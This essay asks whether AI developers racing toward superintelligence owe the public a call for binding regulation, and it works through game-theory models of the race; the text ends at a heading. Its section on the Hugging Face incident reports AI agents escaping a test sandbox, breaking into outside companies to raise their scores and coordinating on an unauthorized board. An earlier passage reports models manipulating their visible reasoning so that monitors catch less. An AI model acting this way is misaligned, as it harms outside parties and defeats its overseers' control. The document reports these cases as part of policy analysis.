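# Whether AI developers racing toward superintelligence have a duty to call for government intervention

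## The race between AI developers and the claim that they should ask to be restrained

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several of them are competing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 2026, leaders of some of these companies said publicly that AI was starting to advance faster than the work of making it safe, and that no company was in a position to slow down alone. One argument is that companies which keep such a race going share responsibility for it and therefore have a "duty to call", which means they owe the public a sincere, active effort to bring about binding government action. Binding action here means rules that apply to every developer in a jurisdiction and carry penalties or the power to block.

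### The developers and the gaps between them

In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the competitors as Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; "perhaps Meta and xAI"; and, as a possible newcomer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft has since set up a superintelligence team, and Meta has renamed its AI research arm to emphasize superintelligence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*.

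The companies describe what they are building in different ways. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* explains that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Amodei says all the companies want a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the equivalent of ten million people, each with the ability of a Nobel laureate in any field. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, but it also proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. A company can therefore take part in the race and still want limits on how quickly superintelligence is built and how powerful it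 becomes.

No developer holds a long lead. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In November 2026, Amodei said the leading US companies were often only a few months apart and Chinese models were generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Epoch AI similarly finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have run about four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

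These numbers are rough, because companies don't release some of their strongest models. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had launched days before. Still, if the gaps are anywhere near this size, a company that stops for a few months risks losing its place.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, so that each advance can speed up the next. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI was doing.

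Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives detailed figures on AI's role in the company's own work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also tests how much faster each new model can make a small training program run without breaking it. Its model achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and another achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

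In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

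People still matter most in choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Similarly, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, as Fortune (2026) reported in September, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

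Nobody has reported a closed loop, in which AI designs and trains its successor unaided. Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" and acknowledged that the trend might stall. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, nevertheless put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that profit from looking close to a breakthrough, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's account. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist and Khan find substantial uncertainty about the whole case but still think it strong enough to justify cheap preparations now.

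The prospect raises the stakes in two ways, the first of which concerns control. The central problem in AI safety is alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Anthropic warns that small alignment failures in today's models could compound as the models build their successors. One of the main safety tools is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.

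The other concerns competition. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that declines to use it falls behind at a growing rate. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that he is not implying that greatly accelerating such research is the right collective action. This closely matches the kind of race the argument depends on, in which each developer moves faster than it would choose to without rivals.

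### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a locked environment during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on the test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent research institute, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident had a large effect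 on opinion inside the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident and recursive self-improvement had convinced him to call for pacing. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure, and he noted that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

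### Some terms from game theory

People often describe the developers' position using game theory. A game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is what a participant gets from a given combination of choices, whether money or anything else it cares about.

Two bakeries on one street, for example, must each decide whether to open on Sundays. Each earns 10 if both stay shut and 7 if both open, because they then share much the same customers and pay an extra day's wages. If only one opens, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. Opening is a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the others do. A bakery that opens earns 12 instead of 10 if its rival is shut, and 7 instead of 5 if its rival is open. Both opening is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice, since a bakery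 that shut while its rival stayed open would drop from 7 to 5. Yet both would earn 10 instead of 7 if both stayed shut.

An equilibrium can exist even when no one has a dominant strategy. For example, drivers keep to the right where everyone else does, but would keep to the left if others kept to the left.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. If the Sunday delivery vans wake the neighbors at five in the morning, neither bakery's accounts include that harm. Even a deal between the bakeries might not help the neighbors, because the owners would choose the hours that suited themselves.

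In the comparison with AI, the developers are the bakeries, training at full speed is opening on Sunday, and the rest of humanity is the neighbors. The bakeries face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI developers do too, or are in a situation more like the drivers', depends on what each company stands to gain and lose.

### The argument in steps

The argument for a duty to call has six premises.

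1. The race raises a serious risk to everyone.
2. No developer can end it alone.
3. Voluntary agreements between developers will not hold.
4. Each developer shares responsibility for the race.
5. Binding government action could end the race or slow it.
6. Those who share responsibility for a risk must take effective steps against it that they can afford.

*Conclusion:* developers must call for binding government action.

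Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical claims about how AI systems, companies and governments behave, so evidence could overturn any of them. Premises 4 and 6 are moral judgments, though premise 4 also depends on facts about what each company has contributed.

The first premise is that AI is dangerous and that racing makes it more so. There is plenty of testimony about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, though this is one expert's personal estimate. There must also be evidence that racing increases the danger. The Hugging Face incident showed a serious failure of control at one company, but it does not by itself show that competition caused the failure.

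On the second premise, Anthropic's view is that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. The third premise is more open to dispute. Anthropic points out that training runs are easy to conceal and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat on an agreement is enormous. But *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, suggests that rival firms can slow down together if they have enough trust and transparency, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 468* (2026).

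These two premises rule out alternatives to government intervention, but rejecting either one would not free the companies of responsibility. Under premise 6, if a single developer could end the race, it should do so, and if agreements between companies held, they should sign one. Only rejecting premise 1 would leave nothing for anyone to be responsible for.

The usual objection to the fifth premise is competition from China. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that rules binding only US companies would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

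In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still defends Anthropic's place near the front, arguing that a leading company can pull the others toward safer practices. That defense may cancel Anthropic's share of the responsibility for the race, or it may only explain why Anthropic accepted that share. This is a moral question that measuring model capabilities will not settle.

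There is also a gap in the argument, because premise 5 concerns what government action could do, while the conclusion concerns asking for it. The conclusion follows only if asking is itself an effective step, meaning that it makes government action more likely, or better when it comes. A statement that a company issues once and then forgets would probably fail that test. So would a campaign the company could not afford, which is why the last two words of premise 6 matter.

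### Three other duties

The duty to call for government intervention is separate from any duty to stop building. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. If he is right, the companies ought to change their own conduct, whatever governments decide. The argument above does not establish that. A developer could accept every premise and keep building while it presses for rules, and whether it may do so needs a separate argument. The duty to call also does not settle which rules to ask for. Amodei and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, both ask for binding government action, but they want different rules. Amodei wants a law that slows development and considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would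 stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

A duty to tell the truth about risks is also distinct from a duty to call for government intervention. Hubinger gave a candid estimate without asking any government to act, and a company could lobby hard for a law while withholding an alarming test result. The two duties overlap when a company's honest opinion bears on which law makes sense. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Lawmakers who hear only that a pause is infeasible cannot tell whether he would want one if it were feasible.

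The duty to call for intervention also differs from the duty to obey existing law, because it concerns rules that legislators have not yet passed. California's SB 53, for example, regulates the safety practices of frontier developers, and Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy that statute while keeping another as its real one. If the charge is fair, it concerns how Anthropic treats an existing rule, and the company could answer it fully without asking for a new one. The duty to call for intervention is a moral obligation, which a company can have even if no court could order it to speak.

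## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The case for government action is simplest if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would then race even if it were sure its rivals would hold back, so goodwill alone could not stop them. But a race can have other structures, and in some, developers would hold back if they trusted one another. The structure depends on how each developer ranks four possible outcomes.

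### The four payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, a US research organization, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or betray the other (defect). Game theorists give each payoff a letter:

- T, the temptation payoff, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
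- R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player if both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For the two bakeries, where opening on Sunday counts as defecting, T, R, P and S are 12, 10, 7 and 5. Defection is dominant because T > R and P > S, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, because R > P.

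Ordering the payoffs differently gives a different game. If R is above T and P is above S, each player wants to do whatever the other does, and the game is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone, so each hunts the stag only if they expect the other to. If T is above R and S is above P, the game is chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. If R is above T and S is above P, cooperation is dominant and there is no dilemma. Some writers call this a harmony game.

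### A model with two developers

A small model shows how an AI race could become any of these games. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Two developers each choose to race or hold back. The prize for building superintelligence is worth V. If both make the same choice, each gets V/2. If only one races, it takes all of V and the other gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each developer C, whichever of them caused it. Its probability is 0 if neither races, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. The expected payoffs are therefore:

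- T = V − p1·C
- R = V/2
- P = V/2 − p2·C
- S = −p1·C

Suppose the rival holds back. A developer that races gets the whole prize instead of half, a gain of V/2, but takes on an expected loss of p1·C. Racing is better if p1·C is less than V/2.

If the rival races, a developer that joins in gets half the prize instead of nothing, again a gain of V/2. Joining also raises the expected loss from p1·C to p2·C. Racing is best if that increase, (p2 − p1)·C, is less than V/2.

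Either condition can hold without the other, which gives four games. Here they are with V = 10:

| Game | C | p1 | p2 | T | R | P | S | A developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8 | 5 | 1 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Assurance game | 60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4 | 5 | −4 | −6 | Do the same as the rival |
| Chicken | 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8 | 5 | −3 | −2 | Do the opposite of the rival |
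| Harmony game | 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 | −7 | −6 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In the assurance game, racing alone adds an expected loss of 6 for a gain of 5, so a developer does better by holding back. Once the rival is racing, joining in adds a loss of only 3 for the same gain, so the developer does better by racing too. In chicken, racing alone is worthwhile because it adds a loss of only 2, but joining a rival is not, because the second racer adds a loss of 6. In general, the second racer must add less danger than the first for the race to be an assurance game, and more for it to be chicken.

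Both developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in all four games. This follows from the assumption that the prize is just as large if both hold back. If restraint delayed or shrank the prize, R would fall, and the developers might prefer mutual racing.

### Beliefs about risk

The developers' estimates of risk can change the game even if the technology stays the same. With p1 = 0.10, p2 = 0.15 and V still at 10, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 50 and an assurance game if C is between 50 and 100. If C is above 100, each should hold back whatever the other does. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so each developer has to act on its own guesses about C, p1 and p2.

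Two developers can also disagree about C, and then one confident developer can start a race that the other does not want. Suppose, with the same probabilities, that a cautious developer puts C at 60 and a confident one puts it at 20. The confident developer races whatever its rival does. The cautious one would hold back if its rival did, but since its rival is racing, it expects −6 from holding back and −4 from racing, so it races too.

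A verbal description of a race is rarely enough to determine which game it is. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to match entries in a catalog of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 entries as involving several actors choosing strategically, and matched each to about three games on average.

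C is also the developer's own loss, not society's. A company cannot lose more than it has, although its leaders may also count their own lives and their families'. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above a catastrophe would cost everyone else 1,000. When both developers race, outsiders face an expected loss of 200, which is 20 times the entire prize and is not in the table. The researcher Katja Grace made a similar point about prizes in a 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She wrote that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care much more.

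### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Writers who deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma usually argue that racing is too dangerous to appeal even to a selfish player. Grace (2022), an early proponent of this view, proposed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* trying to avert dangerous machines instead of building rival ones sooner. In *Time* she compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might go first and would sprint less carefully. One of the competitors can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one.

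*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, turns this into a threshold. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get zero. If one builds and keeps control, it wins and the other loses by the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Whether one side builds or both do, there is some probability that the winner loses control of its AI, dooming everyone.

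Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of winning safely, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the chance of doom multiplied by how bad doom would be. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the two balance when the chance of doom is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, they balance at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below the balance point and an assurance game when it is above. The essay was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual restraint would work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". His claim holds only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

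The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called it "probably non-negligible". The essay concludes that, given these leaders' own views of the risk, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

The probabilities in these quotations don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because the answer also depends on how much a leader values winning relative to avoiding doom, and none of the quotations includes that ratio. A commenter on the essay pointed out that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost forever, which would make winning worth a great deal to that person. Someone who valued winning as highly as avoiding doom would still be in a prisoner's dilemma at a 40% risk.

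Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. The researchers chose this figure with the help of expert surveys. Four other quantities vary:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard.
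- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, takes a safe win, worth 1, as its unit.
- The uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can overcome a lead in capability.

If its rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

where L is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the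 lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues call these three regimes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, can appear when one state has a clear lead. The frontrunner pauses to avoid a disaster because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little chance unless it cuts corners. The two-developer model cannot produce Subversion because its developers are identical, but Subversion matters for any plan that relies on the leader setting a good example.

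These thresholds look low for a disaster that might end civilization. But a state that pauses in this model can still win, with the same chance as an equally capable rival that also pauses. Pausing in the model is therefore more like careful development than a ban, whereas a real moratorium would require both states to give up the prize while it lasted. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These show rising concern, but not how any government weighs catastrophe against supremacy. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions currently hold as a separate question.

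### When a rival is already racing

RAND's analysis, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shares with the LessWrong essay an assumption that favors racing once a rival has started. It models two identical countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If one or both accelerate, each country loses c.

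The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. Suppose that accelerating alone would raise a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, and that coming first is worth 60 more than coming second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 15, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 15. If c is above 15, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Despite their report's title, they present both games as possible, and which one the countries are in depends on their shared view of the risk.

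The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the two-developer model, p1 therefore equals p2, so a developer that joins a race adds no danger. Joining is always the best reply to a racing rival, which rules out both chicken and harmony. An appendix to the RAND report dismisses chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, but that conclusion depends on the fixed cost, and Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if the cost grew with the number of racers. The LessWrong essay reaches the same result by assuming that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so only the winner's mistakes matter.

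Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe destroys leader and follower alike. Because a player faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, the catastrophe cancels out of the decision. In the model, even the worst catastrophe therefore deters no one, and players deploy even when their expected payoff is negative. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region". He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they leave the prize for winning intact.

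Tan says his result differs from RAND's because RAND models a decision made before the race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. The two results are compatible because an assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. Once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, even if both would prefer to hold back together.

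His argument depends on the doubtful claim that one more racer adds no danger. A second developer working at full speed creates another chance of a serious mistake and leaves the first developer less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A payoff table leaves this out because it holds the rival's choice fixed. The disaster cancels out of the comparison between racing and holding back only if the developer's decision affects neither the disaster's likelihood nor the rival's choice.

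### How much trust restraint needs

In an assurance game, a developer can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will. With the numbers in the table, holding back gains 1 if the rival also holds back (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 if the rival races (−6 instead of −4). A developer should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two in three. If C rises from 60 to 80, holding back gains 3 if the rival also holds back and loses only 1 if the rival races, so any chance above one in four is enough.

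Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between states is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. They grant the premises of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But they argue that these premises also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the data centers before superintelligence is built. If the state that built it lost control, a technology able to overpower armies could overpower that state too. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

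They also concede that a threat to everyone's survival doesn't necessarily deter a state from building superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence it built would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it builds. Restraint becomes attractive only when it makes the rival less likely to build.

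Either commitment or verification could supply the missing confidence. A commitment changes the payoffs so that a player who has promised to hold back would lose by breaking the promise. Katzke and Futerman count a public statement as a weak commitment, because the speaker risks only its reputation. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing, without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman think it could work even if it were far from perfect, because mutual racing is so much worse than mutual restraint. One obstacle is that inspectors may learn more than they need to. Political scientists have blamed this problem for the rarity of arms control treaties, and companies would similarly worry about their trade secrets.

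How much trust is enough also depends on how bad it would be to lose, though in the LessWrong essay's model this doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and doom would be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71% confident. Fear of a rival's victory therefore raises the trust an agreement requires, even when both sides would like one.

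### From states to companies

Most of these models are about states. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies. Katzke and Futerman also model states, as do Roussel and colleagues. The LessWrong essay applies its model to Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to the United States and China, and Tan writes about both nations and firms.

The central result also applies to companies, because the algebra doesn't depend on who the players are. If a player would lose more than it gained by racing alone, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. It is less clear that companies meet this condition, because war and the end of democracy harm a state in ways that they don't harm a company's finances. A company might even welcome the power that superintelligence gave it. But a government can punish companies, whereas no higher authority can punish the United States or China. Two companies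 in the same country could therefore avoid a prisoner's dilemma that two states could not.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tests this most directly. It models two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than a company's top speed. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. At low levels of risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, as in an assurance game. At high levels, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Selfish companies can therefore restrain each other, but only if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

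In Fudenberg and Koh's equations, pacing together is more profitable than racing together for two companies level with each other only if the rate of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth that racing brings. If racing made both companies' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, pacing would be more profitable only if the chance of disaster were at least about 18% a year. Below that, both companies prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to the public could still be enormous. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profit, and they note that companies that cared about social losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

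Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a company can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Developers already keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

Repeated choices do not remove the problem. In a second version of the RAND model, countries choose a pace and earn interim returns in every round until somebody develops AGI. If one country accelerates, its rival can punish it by accelerating from then on. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint earns better interim returns than mutual acceleration. As the chance of AGI in each round rises, less time remains for punishment and the final prize matters more. Restraint that was stable when AGI seemed distant could therefore break down as it approached. Both versions have only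 two players, and adding developers changes the odds in ways that need separate analysis.

### What each game implies for the duty

In a prisoner's dilemma, developers need enforcement to hold back. With the numbers in the table, a penalty of more than 3 on any developer that races would make holding back the dominant strategy. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 6. A developer should want such a law out of self-interest, because it would get 5 instead of 1. It can therefore race and ask for the law without contradiction, and it gives up little by fulfilling the duty to call. Tan proposes two other ways to change the payoffs. Liability that falls only on the company that deploys an unsafe system doesn't cancel out, because its rival does not pay it. Sharing the winner's prize reduces the gain from being first. Developers also need enforcement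 in Chicken, because each would race if it expected the other to hold back.

In an assurance game, developers need a credible way to show one another that they are holding back, but they don't need penalties if they all see the risk the same way. A developer that says it is trapped has a weaker excuse than it would in a prisoner's dilemma, because it could offer to slow down if others do and open its work to inspection. Government can still help by sending inspectors whom rivals have to admit, and by binding any developer confident enough to race anyway. A public call for regulation gives rivals little assurance by itself. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also benefit from the law, so calling for it doesn't prove that a developer would hold back without it.

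Developers that misjudge the risk need information. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She pictures rival cities racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The other cities' haste is no evidence about what is inside. If developers are misjudging the risk in this way, then publishing alarming test results, or asking government to require such tests, could slow the race with less burden than a penalty. Information will not help, however, if developers have judged their own risk correctly and most of the loss would fall on other people. The law then has to penalize racing, and developers that collectively profit from the race would be acting against their own interest if they called for such a law.

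## How competition pushes developers past a safe speed

In the two-player games, each developer either races or holds back. Real developers mostly make smaller choices, such as whether to test a model for another month or how much computing power to move from safety research to the next training run. Each choice makes a developer slightly faster or slower, and a company can end up going very fast without ever deciding to race.

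### One step faster

In this invented example, four competing developers can each speed up by one step. A developer that speeds up while its rivals keep their current speed gains 1, because it takes business from them. If all four speed up, they keep their relative positions and nobody gains. A developer that keeps its current speed while the other three speed up loses 1. Each developer's gain is its own step minus the average step of its rivals, so it is always 1 better off speeding up, whatever its rivals do.

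Each step also adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cause society a loss of 1,000, of which the developer would bear 10. Speeding up therefore carries an expected loss of 0.05 for the developer and 5 for society. Because 0.05 is much less than the possible gain of 1, all four developers speed up. They gain nothing, since each could gain only what its rivals lost, and together they impose an expected loss of 20. Each developer ignores 99% of the harm it risks.

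The developers also lose, because each bears some of the danger from all four steps, at an expected cost of 0.2. All of them would therefore be better off with a binding agreement not to speed up. But such an agreement would protect the public only by coincidence. If speeding up together also brought each developer 0.5 in earlier revenue, the four would jointly gain 2 and lose 0.8, so they would agree to speed up even though society would still face the expected cost of 20.

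Nothing makes developers stop after one step, either. If each further step is worth another 1 to a developer, it keeps accelerating until a step adds 1 to its own expected losses. By then, a single step raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points and adds 100 to society's expected losses.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

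A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. Against this, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

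s = µ / (e·n)

If this is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because a team's recklessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, and a team with more rivals wins less often.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

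| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. The bottom row shows an exception. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

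Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Under that assumption, extra teams affect the danger only by changing how everyone behaves. If losing teams could also have accidents, as each developer can in the speed example, every new team would add some danger directly.

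### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

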